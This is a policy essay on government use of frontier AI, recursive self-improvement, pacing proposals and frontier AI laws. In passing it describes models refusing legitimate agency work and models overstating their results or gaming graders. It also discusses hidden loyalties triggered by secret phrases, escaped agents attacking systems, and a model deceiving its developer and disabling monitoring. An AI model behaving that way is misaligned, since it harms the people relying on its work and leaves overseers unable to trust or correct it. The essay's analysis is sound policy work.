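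The democratic argument is a good reason for the department to choose another supplier, and Anthropic repeatedly offered to help it switch. The argument does not justify Hegseth's attempt to stop contractors from using Claude in work unrelated to defence. It also depends on "lawful" being a sufficient limit, but where the law does not yet address what the technology can do, the executive decides for itself what is lawful, often in secret.

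### Why obedience is not enough

In this dispute, the developer and the user wanted different things, so the department could see a refusal by Claude as a malfunction even though Anthropic intended it. Making Claude more obedient to the user would solve the department's problem but also remove a protection against misuse by the department.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) examines the most extreme form of this conflict, in which future AI far outperforms people at virtually all intellectual work. The paper calls such AI aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want. A misaligned system might try to take power from humanity, since power and resources are useful for almost any goal, while an aligned one would give that power to whoever controlled it. A would-be dictator could not rely on a system with aims of its own, so solving alignment helps to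 create the risk of misuse.

One objection is that extreme power might give a system little that moderate power would not, and that seizing extreme power has downsides. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that extreme power seems to serve many open-ended goals, such as maximising pleasure, better than moderate power, and that a sufficiently superior system could probably seize it with few downsides. Another objection is that training may give a system a bundle of competing habits instead of a single goal. They answer that such a system could probably still plan, and would therefore see that power was useful. Their replies depend on guesses about systems much stronger than today's, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung claim only that the argument is credible.

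They conclude that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it follow harmful ones more reliably. But they call this a tradeoff, not an inescapable dilemma, because in principle a technique could reduce misalignment without making misuse easier. One candidate would be to train a model to follow ordinary instructions but refuse to help anyone seize power. They also consider good governance essential, along with methods for controlling systems that might misbehave.

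The Washington ruling makes that solution harder to adopt. According to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority cited the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude as a reason for the department's fear. By that reasoning, a model trained to refuse to help with a coup could count as a supply chain risk. But the department has a point about reliability, since the refusals at the disease-control agency show that a model can turn down legitimate work.

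### AI-enabled coups

A coup normally needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and it can fail if enough of them refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of the people who might refuse. The three dangers they describe are AI systems loyal to one leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to powerful AI. Nobody has yet carried out such a coup, so their argument rests on scenarios, but parts of it can be compared with what governments and companies do now.

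A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader. Present practice is far from this, since the department demanded lawful uses rather than personal loyalty, and armed forces still rely on people for most of their work. The June memorandum places AI under the constitutional chain of command. But the president heads that chain, and a system that obeys orders from above will also obey unlawful ones unless a person or its own training stops it. The White House's summary requires systems to be "steerable" and "controllable" but does not mention refusing unlawful orders.

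An executive, an employee or an intruder could give a model a hidden loyalty by secretly training it to serve them. If the model later helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. Michael's memorandum warned of "hidden biases or backdoors" in Claude, but the record before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California contained no evidence of any. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier than other "black box" models. That is not entirely reassuring, because it means the eight new suppliers' models could have the same problem. The department and outside cloud companies test each new Claude model with prompts that imitate real work. These tests should reveal poor performance, but they could easily miss a loyalty that appears only after a secret phrase or in a political crisis.

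Exclusive access is the closest of the three to present practice. In April, Anthropic chose who could use Mythos. In June, the Commerce Department made the company cut off all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and the public model Fable 5, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*. The research model that attacked Hugging Face was available only inside OpenAI. Safety was a reason for some of these restrictions, so some critics think safety rules themselves concentrate power.

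Buying from eight companies makes the department less dependent on any one of them, but it doesn't give Congress or the courts their own access. Because open-weight models limit an exclusive advantage to months, they offer some protection against a slow accumulation of power, but less against a coup, which can succeed in days.

### How smaller wars might raise the risk

Governments have the most reason to use AI quickly, and the least patience with limits on it, during a war. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that researchers have focused too much on wars between great powers. They examine other wars, including civil wars, proxy wars and wars between a great power and a smaller state. The American campaign in Iran would count as one of these.

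Kempkey and colleagues first consider whether a small war could grow into a great-power war. Their model multiplies the rate of small wars by the chance that great powers join in, the chance that the conflict then escalates, and the chance that attempts to calm it fail. If each of these three chances were 10 percent, an invented number, one small war in a thousand would become a great-power war. If AI doubled each chance, for instance by leaving leaders less time to decide, eight in a thousand would. They note that no Cold War proxy conflict ended in a great-power war, but attribute this to careful crisis management that sometimes barely succeeded and that faster decisions could undermine.

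Kempkey and colleagues' second concern is catastrophic terrorism, since fighters can learn skills in a war zone that they can't learn from manuals. Mexican cartels' drone attacks rose from five in 2020 to 233 in 2022, although so far human skill has spread from war zones, not AI. They think smaller wars probably raise the expected harm from terrorism, mainly by making attacks more likely to succeed. They are less sure that attacks would become more severe.

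These judgements concern the direction of each effect, not its size. Kempkey and colleagues also did not estimate the risk from great-power war, so they cannot compare it with the risk from smaller wars. They still make a reasonable case for studying smaller wars.

The paper calls its discussion of loss of control its most speculative part and does not try to express it as a formula. It suggests that a government under pressure might hastily deploy a poorly aligned system, give it work that overstretched officials used to do, and fail to notice when it goes wrong. This scenario assumes that smaller powers obtain highly capable AI, and better monitoring could reduce the danger. The Anthropic dispute supports only the more modest claim that war can weaken the usual checks. In wartime, the department kept using a model it had declared a risk, and the appeals court was reluctant to interfere,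 though neither was a loss of control.

### What a policy would have to do when the user makes the rules

Most safety rules rely on the government to enforce them against someone else. When the government is the user, people outside the executive's command have to enforce them.

Congress should have set the main limits before autumn 2025, when the department asked for "all lawful uses". It could have decided when a weapon may kill without human approval, and whether agencies may use AI to combine lawfully held data on ordinary Americans. That would have answered the government's strongest argument, because elected lawmakers would have set the limits, and an "any lawful use" contract would have included them. Companies' promises, such as those in the White House Accord of September 2026, cannot impose such limits because they do not bind the government as a customer.

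Members of Congress with security clearances should also receive regular reports on which AI models the military uses and what it uses them for. Suppliers should be free to answer lawmakers' questions in confidence. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* reports that an executive order now requires contractors to tell the White House about requests from Congress, which could discourage contractors from speaking openly.

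Procurement rules should require each contract to list the forbidden uses and identify who in the government decides doubtful cases, so that nobody has to call the supplier during an operation. Evaluators independent of the supplier and the military command should check each model for hidden loyalties before it enters service and after every update. The June memorandum's ban on unapproved changes helps prevent tampering by a supplier. The memorandum should also require more than one office to approve any change, because otherwise a single official could have a model's refusals removed in secret.

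A supplier that openly refuses to allow a particular use of its product should lose the contract and nothing more. Congress could ensure this by writing Henderson's reading into the 2018 law, so that only deception or sabotage would make a supplier a security risk. The change could have helped Anthropic only if Congress had made it before March 2026.

Because Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, only the government could keep a full record. A policy should have required one by March 2025, when Claude Gov entered service. The record should show who gave each important instruction, which version of the model received it and what the model did. An inspector general or a court should be able to read it without permission from the commanders involved. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting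 by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. Such reporting would help, but suppliers can report only what they see.

American soldiers have a duty to disobey clearly unlawful orders, and a model that takes over their work should be trained to do the same. But a model often lacks the facts to judge whether an order is lawful, and a mistaken refusal in battle could get people killed. The model should therefore refuse automatically only in a few flagrant cases, such as an order to use force against the legislature, stop an election or hide instructions from auditors, and a named person should decide doubtful cases. Commanders should see the refusals tested before they rely on the system, and these rules have to be in force before AI replaces the people who can now refuse unlawful orders.

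## AI that helps build its successors, and the proposals to slow it

AI companies are using their models for a growing share of their research, including the work of building more capable models, which then help build the next ones. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that it was starting across the industry and asked competitors and governments to help slow it. Evidence from inside the companies supports part of his claim but conflicts on how much AI contributes.

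### How the loop could speed up or fade

METR (2026) wrote in a July note that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any process in which a model's abilities feed back into improving models, while others reserve it for development that runs without people. In full recursive self-improvement, a model would build its successor with no human involvement, which no model can yet do. In the partial version seen in 2026, models write code, run experiments and analyse results, but people still direct the work.

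This kind of loop does not necessarily accelerate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one generation of models takes 12 months to develop and that each generation makes research 50 percent faster, but each further improvement needs 20 percent more research than the last because the easy ideas have gone. The next three generations would take 9.6, 7.7 and 6.1 months. If each generation made research only 10 percent faster, the next two would take 13.1 and 14.3 months, and progress would keep slowing. METR considers the link between a model's abilities and the rate of new ideas the most uncertain part of the problem.

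Computing power could also limit the loop, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, study whether research labour can replace chips. They use a standard economic equation, which in a simplified form is

R = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where R is research output, C is computing power, L is labour (human or AI), and ρ expresses how easily one can replace the other. If C stays at 1 and labour grows a hundredfold, output grows about thirtyfold when ρ is 0.5, but it only doubles when ρ is −1. In the second case, even unlimited AI labour could never do more than double the pace. Whitfill and Wu fitted two versions of the equation to data from four AI companies for 2014 to 2024. One implied that labour can replace chips, and the other, which allowed for the growing scale of frontier experiments, implied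 that it cannot.

Experiments also take time. If training and testing a model takes three months however good the researchers are, a company cannot produce more than four generations a year. Someone also has to judge which experiments are worth running. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan, two analysts at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, find less evidence of AI improving at this judgment than at programming. In one encouraging result, Anthropic's models worked for several days on an open problem in AI safety and achieved a 97 percent improvement, compared with 23 percent for human researchers. But there were only two human researchers, and a problem with a measurable score is easier for a model than deciding which problem matters.

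### Evidence of acceleration

METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on interviews and internal data, including results from unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's guess that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. On these figures, Anthropic would have progressed at roughly 1.2 times its old pace without help from AI.

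The estimate depends on the method and on which models are included. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that alternative methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. The index also favours tasks that are easy to check. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times and was not confident.

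In informal polls, employees reported much larger gains, estimating that they were around 12 times as productive with the newest model as they would have been without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Anthropic's staff were also merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, calculates that this implies each researcher's output more than doubled, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. One person's output can rise much faster than a company's progress, because everyone still has to wait for chips and experiments.

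Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors go faster. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. But METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

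OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, uses a different measure, log-perplexity, and reports scores on OpenAI's own code. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Log-perplexity, also called loss, measures how badly the model does this on text it has not seen. The probabilities in the table follow from OpenAI's scores if the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual.

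| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Model used for new mathematics | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking proofs |
| Expected later | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the resources spent on training, would suggest a slowdown. But progress in the earlier period was unusually slow. The blogger Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when almost all of OpenAI's gains came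 from later stages of training. OpenAI also attributes most of the 2026 acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation. The sevenfold figure is therefore good evidence that pretraining improved faster, but it does little to show that AI is speeding up its own development. Pachocki thinks this feedback loop could matter much more as soon as 2027, if models begin to find simple improvements in pretraining that people have missed for years.

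### Evidence that AI is still an assistant

Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress. AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The lab credited the above-trend result of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment.

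On 29 November The News International quoted DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, as calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. This is hard to reconcile with the October report, unless much changed in a few weeks or Kavukcuoglu was counting any help from AI as recursive self-improvement. The October report deserves more weight because it included measurements and because a company launching new models has a reason to describe them as self-improving.

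In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested the harder part of research by asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they knew of the human method.

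In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam raises a related objection to forecasts extrapolated from benchmarks. Data from inside OpenAI and Google show that models complete much shorter tasks in real work than those forecasts imply, and that the gap grew between June and October. This seriously weakens predictions of full automation within months, but it weakens METR's estimate less, because a model that needs frequent correction can still make its users faster. The evidence is fairly good that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, and much weaker that any company is close to doing such research without people.

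### Why misuse and misalignment meet in this setting

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, and these models were behind the gains METR measured. Customers had never used them, so any harm they did to the next model's training would have come before any release, as the July intrusion did.

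A misaligned model could affect its successors without planning to. Suppose it has learned to please its grader, like the versions of o3 that Højmark and colleagues studied, and its developer asks it to write the tests for the next model. It may write tests that reward the same habit and then judge the results favourably. Each generation would look better by the standards of the one before. A model could also pass down a hidden loyalty that someone had deliberately trained into it in the same way.

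Faster progress also makes it harder to prepare for misuse. If leading companies improve their models twice as fast as before, a four-month lead over open-weight models represents as much progress as an eight-month lead did previously. Defenders still have four months to repair software, but they have to prepare for a larger jump in what attackers can do. The larger gap also gives the leading company more power over everyone else. Fist and Khan warn that one company could gain a large advantage in hacking or persuasion while the public still uses much weaker models. None of these dangers requires full recursive self-improvement, although it would make each of them worse.

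### Amodei's two essays

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave the acceleration in AI research and the intrusion at Hugging Face as two reasons for slowing down. He feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar misalignment could take over a large share of the internet's computers. He thought a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, but that an extra year or two now would let researchers study systems that deceive and cheat.

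His plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with nearly the same access as employees, to check whether it kept its safety promises. The Indian Express adds that they would have desks, badges and company laptops. Banks already work under similar supervision. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, especially China.

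On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned this into five principles for legislation. The details below come from Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

| Principle | What the law would require of frontier companies | What Anthropic had done |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess each new frontier model when training or internal use begins, and report serious incidents | Published risk reports |
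| Testing and audits | Let officials or licensed outsiders test models, with power to block training, internal use or release | Worked with METR and with government testers in Britain and the United States |
| Embedded evaluators | Give outsiders access similar to an employee's | Begun |
| Speed limit | Wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work | Adopted a 14-day wait |
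| Pacing the frontier | Stop at set levels of capability until safety has improved to match | Delayed the next model's pretraining by at least six weeks, to January |

Amodei would have a qualified agency set the capability levels, and he proposes no values himself. He also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply. Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and planned to add more than 100. It describes its measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

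The evaluators may have less access than Amodei promised. Zvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies are withholding some access to protect their trade secrets. The separate METR assessment shows why this matters, since METR could examine Anthropic's data but still could not show the public why it had reached its conclusions.

The speed limit would matter most if progress became very fast. A 90-day wait changes little when generations are a year apart, but it limits a company to about four generations a year. Anthropic finished a model roughly every month or two between July and October, so a wait of 60 to 90 days could have kept each one from helping with the next. A 14-day wait would have left most of that interval free. The rule would also need to define "much more capable" precisely, or a company could avoid the wait by improving its models in small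 steps. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed a wait.

### Support from rivals and refusals from governments

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis backed the September essay. Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Musk at first wrote only "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. He later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new abilities from the public. More than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies also signed a letter asking the government to support international work on the tools needed to pace automated AI development.

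OpenAI published a proposal a few hours after Amodei's second essay. It wants industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, and these limits could rise as safeguards improve. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause in training as a reason for common standards. OpenAI did not specify how the limits would be enforced or what role governments would play.

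In September, President Trump rejected a slowdown. The newsletter writer Alberto quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, also disagreed with slowing down. In China, the state-run Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. The charge has some basis, because Amodei would keep advanced chips from China while asking it to accept limits.

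### The case for a halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think pacing development would be far from enough. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that because developers grow AI systems through training and do not design their goals, a system much more intelligent than people would probably end up with goals nobody chose and kill everyone in pursuing them. In their view, researchers could not correct the error afterwards, so their method would have to work the first time, on a system more capable than any they had tested. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty that stops development and supervises large collections of chips.

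Amodei agrees that the danger is real but thinks careful engineering can make it very small. The disagreement depends largely on whether studying today's models shows how stronger ones will behave. The July intrusion partly supports Amodei, because researchers learned a great deal from it. But models increasingly recognise tests, so good results from a weaker model may not carry over to a stronger one. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object that nobody can reliably determine a model's future dangers, so approving models one by one could legitimise dangerous development. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI adds that nothing Amodei proposes would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

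Amodei calls a halt infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might get ahead and people would lose AI's benefits. The first reason applies only if the United States halts without China. Zvi asks Amodei to say whether a halt would be desirable if every relevant country took part, which would separate the two objections. Inspectors can check a ban on large training runs more easily than a rule that makes training conditional on safety improvements. But a halt would sacrifice much more if the danger turned out to be small, and it would become harder to enforce as training came to need fewer chips.

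### Is pacing self-serving or unworkable?

Other critics suspect that Anthropic wants rules that protect its position. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could shut it down. He also expects companies with large legal teams to write the rules and keep newcomers out. Amodei told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic tries to favour proposals that slow frontier companies and exempt smaller ones. Such exemptions would protect small firms, but not a challenger that grows too large to qualify.

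Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees with much of the November essay, but judging by Anthropic's lobbying, he thinks the company wants to race ahead with as little oversight as possible. The only federal bill it had promoted was an October draft that would have limited the government's power to block dangerous models. That record is stronger evidence than suspicion about motives, and Anthropic could answer his criticism by supporting a bill that contains all five principles. But a waiting period could work even if Anthropic's motives were bad, and the proposed one would bind Anthropic too.

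Competition is the main practical obstacle to slowing down. Rodriguez (2026) explains in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that a company that holds back may lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals, so each wants another to slow down first. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while its rivals were discussing restraint. An agreement among the companies could solve this, but customers have already sued them over their public support for a slowdown, alleging an illegal agreement among competitors.

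### What the United States and China could agree on

The White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents when it hosted a Chinese state visit in September 2026. If an escaped American agent attacked a Chinese hospital, a quick explanation over the hotline might prevent retaliation. But the hotline works only if whoever reports the incident knows what has happened, and OpenAI did not know during the July intrusion.

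Amodei would begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, and leave a limit on recursive self-improvement for later. These agreements differ greatly in how much each side could check the other's compliance.

| Promise | What the other country could check | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Report serious incidents | Attacks on its own networks | Incidents that stay inside a company |
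| Refuse help with biological weapons | Answers from public and open-weight models | Military and unreleased models |
| Test models before release | Whether its own tests of a released model give similar results | Models used only internally |
| Limit the size of training runs | Large data centres, their power supply and chip deliveries | Smaller runs with better methods |
| Wait before using a model in research | Very little from outside | Almost any violation |

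The waiting period is the part of Amodei's plan aimed most directly at recursive self-improvement, and it is the hardest to verify from abroad. Evaluators inside companies could check it, but China and the United States would each have to trust evaluators in the other country, and both would worry about spies.

Export controls make agreement harder. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in foreign data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. According to Diario TI, American rules on remote access led Nvidia to suspend shipments to South-East Asia. The Business Times reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses remote access entirely. Because the controls slow China without its consent, China has less reason to accept further limits and more reason to build its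 own chips or obtain them secretly, which would make chips harder to count.

Amodei sees the controls as a way to give American companies time. He says these companies are sometimes six to 12 months ahead of Chinese companies, so a six-week delay uses up about a tenth to a quarter of that lead. The same delay uses up about two thirds of Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64-day gap. He also argues that a wider lead over the next three to five years would give both countries more room to negotiate. That schedule fits badly with his fear of a far more dangerous group of agents within a year. If he is right about the danger, the two governments need a modest agreement now, while controls are still in dispute.

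### What a policy would have to measure

To slow AI research, a regulator first has to know how fast it is progressing, including in unreleased models. One possible measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, but OpenAI's published scores come from its private code, and developers split text into tokens in different ways. An independent body could keep a secret set of texts and score every model per character instead of per token to make the results easier to compare. It would also need to test abilities that models gain after pretraining, such as step-by-step reasoning, which does not lower perplexity.

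The regulator would have to measure AI's contribution separately. Companies could randomly assign the newest model or an older one to similar research projects and compare the results. Repeating this with each generation would show whether the feedback loop was getting stronger. The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure, as DeepMind's experience shows, and so are employees' impressions.

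A waiting period requires simpler records of when each model finished training and of every later use of it in research on more capable models. Embedded evaluators would need direct access to these logs. The logs should also include how much computing power goes to experiments that models choose and run themselves, because a rise would be an early sign that people were becoming less involved in the research.

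Pacing also requires a measure of safety to compare with capability. Evaluators could plant the same kinds of misbehaviour in the ordinary work of each generation of models and measure the share that monitoring catches. If that share falls as capability rises, the company should have to stop using the new model for research until the share recovers.

Regulators needed a baseline by October 2025, before Anthropic's acceleration began, but METR had to reconstruct one from the company's data a year later. Anthropic plans to begin its next pretraining run in January 2027, and Pachocki thinks AI could transform pretraining research that year. The logs and the first comparable measurements should therefore be in place by January. Companies may have good reasons to keep some results from the public, but regulators need the unredacted results to tell whether anyone has slowed down.

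## Binding law in California, New York and the European Union

California, New York and the European Union have binding laws on severe risks from the most capable AI models. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December and its final, amended version in March 2026. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates many uses of AI and has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. The two American laws mostly require developers to publish their own safety plans and report serious incidents. The EU law also lets a regulator make a developer withdraw a model.

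### Who must do what, and how fast

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended | EU: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations; extra duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | The same thresholds | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations; the Commission can add others |
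| Risk covered | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Much the same as California | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society |
| What developers publish | A safety framework (large developers) and a report with each new frontier model | Much the same as California | A summary of the training data; most safety documents go only to the regulator |
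| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
| Use inside the company | Covered | Covered, largely as in California | Covered only in part |
| Who enforces | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

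According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), California requires every covered developer to publish a report on each new frontier model, tell the state about critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, normally every three months, send the state a summary of the risks from using their own models internally.

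MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's bill originally covered only models whose training also cost more than $100 million in computing, and that the final version adopted California's definition. Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, point to two remaining differences, which are that New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and lets a new office in its Department of Financial Services write rules. New York may therefore be able to fill in details without waiting for its legislature.

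The AI Act requires a provider to evaluate its model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The safety and security chapter of a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out these duties in detail. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, and Meta refused. Signatories must examine four risks for every covered model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale hacking; and harmful manipulation. They decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, and they send the AI Office a report on each model before release.

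### Differences that matter

SB 53 covers mass harm that results when a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or evades the control of its developer or user. A model that manipulated millions of voters would probably not meet this definition, but it could pose a systemic risk under EU law. California's narrower definition is easier to apply, but it means that some incidents count only after people have been hurt.

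California and the EU also differ in who decides whether a company is doing enough. In California, a company writes its own framework, and the state can sue if the company breaks it. A developer that follows an undemanding framework is therefore in a strong legal position. In the EU, reducing systemic risk is itself a legal duty, so the Commission can find a company's measures inadequate even if the company did everything it had promised.

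The state laws make more information public, which helps journalists, researchers and customers compare companies. The EU regulator can see documents that no company would publish, such as detailed results on biological weapons. METR's experience at Anthropic, where the public saw less than half of the most informative evidence, suggests that governments need both public disclosure and confidential access.

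### How the laws count computing

All three laws use training compute to determine which models they cover. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation such as multiplying two numbers. A common estimate of pretraining compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives 1.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU threshold and well below the American one. Reaching the American threshold of 10^26 operations would take about 29,000 chips running for 100 days, if each performed 4 × 10^14 operations a second.

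Legislators like to use training compute as a measure because a developer knows the approximate figure before training starts and cannot easily dispute it. Compute has also been a useful guide to a model's ability. Until recently, the main worry was that fixed thresholds would cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concluded from similar projections that regulators would have to cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold.

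Anthropic revealed the opposite problem in December 2026, when its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, and many with far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, added that some of these models had advanced the frontier, as IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms.

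### Which Claude models escape

SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations applies to the total computing used in the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes, a point that La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* also makes. If pretraining takes 7 × 10^25 operations and reinforcement learning another 4 × 10^25, neither stage reaches the threshold alone, but the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the law covers the model.

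Anthropic's figure would therefore mean little if it left out reinforcement learning. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that McCandlish confirmed the figure includes it. On that basis, most of the Claude models released in 2026 are not "frontier models" under SB 53 and will not be under the RAISE Act.

The company is still covered if it has ever trained, or begun to train, a model above the threshold. Kaplan said "most", so some models may exceed it, and a commenter on backslashN's post guesses that the larger Mythos and Fable models do. Anthropic would then still need a framework and have to protect whistleblowers, but the duties attached to a particular model would not apply to those below the threshold. If a Claude model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations deceived its developer and disabled its monitoring, SB 53 would not require Anthropic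 to tell anyone. A rival that kept every model below the threshold would have no duties under the law.

The EU is better placed to cover a Claude model because its threshold of 10^25 operations is ten times lower than the American one. It also counts more computing toward that threshold, since the Act's explanatory recitals include what a developer uses to generate synthetic training data. A Claude model could still fall below 10^25, but the Commission can designate a model on other grounds, including its abilities and its number of users. The American laws include no such power.

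McCandlish says that Anthropic has recommended 10^25 as the threshold for large developers since June. He expects this threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently. He also says the current threshold left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. This claim is hard to check because developers usually keep their training figures secret, and Anthropic does not know OpenAI's.

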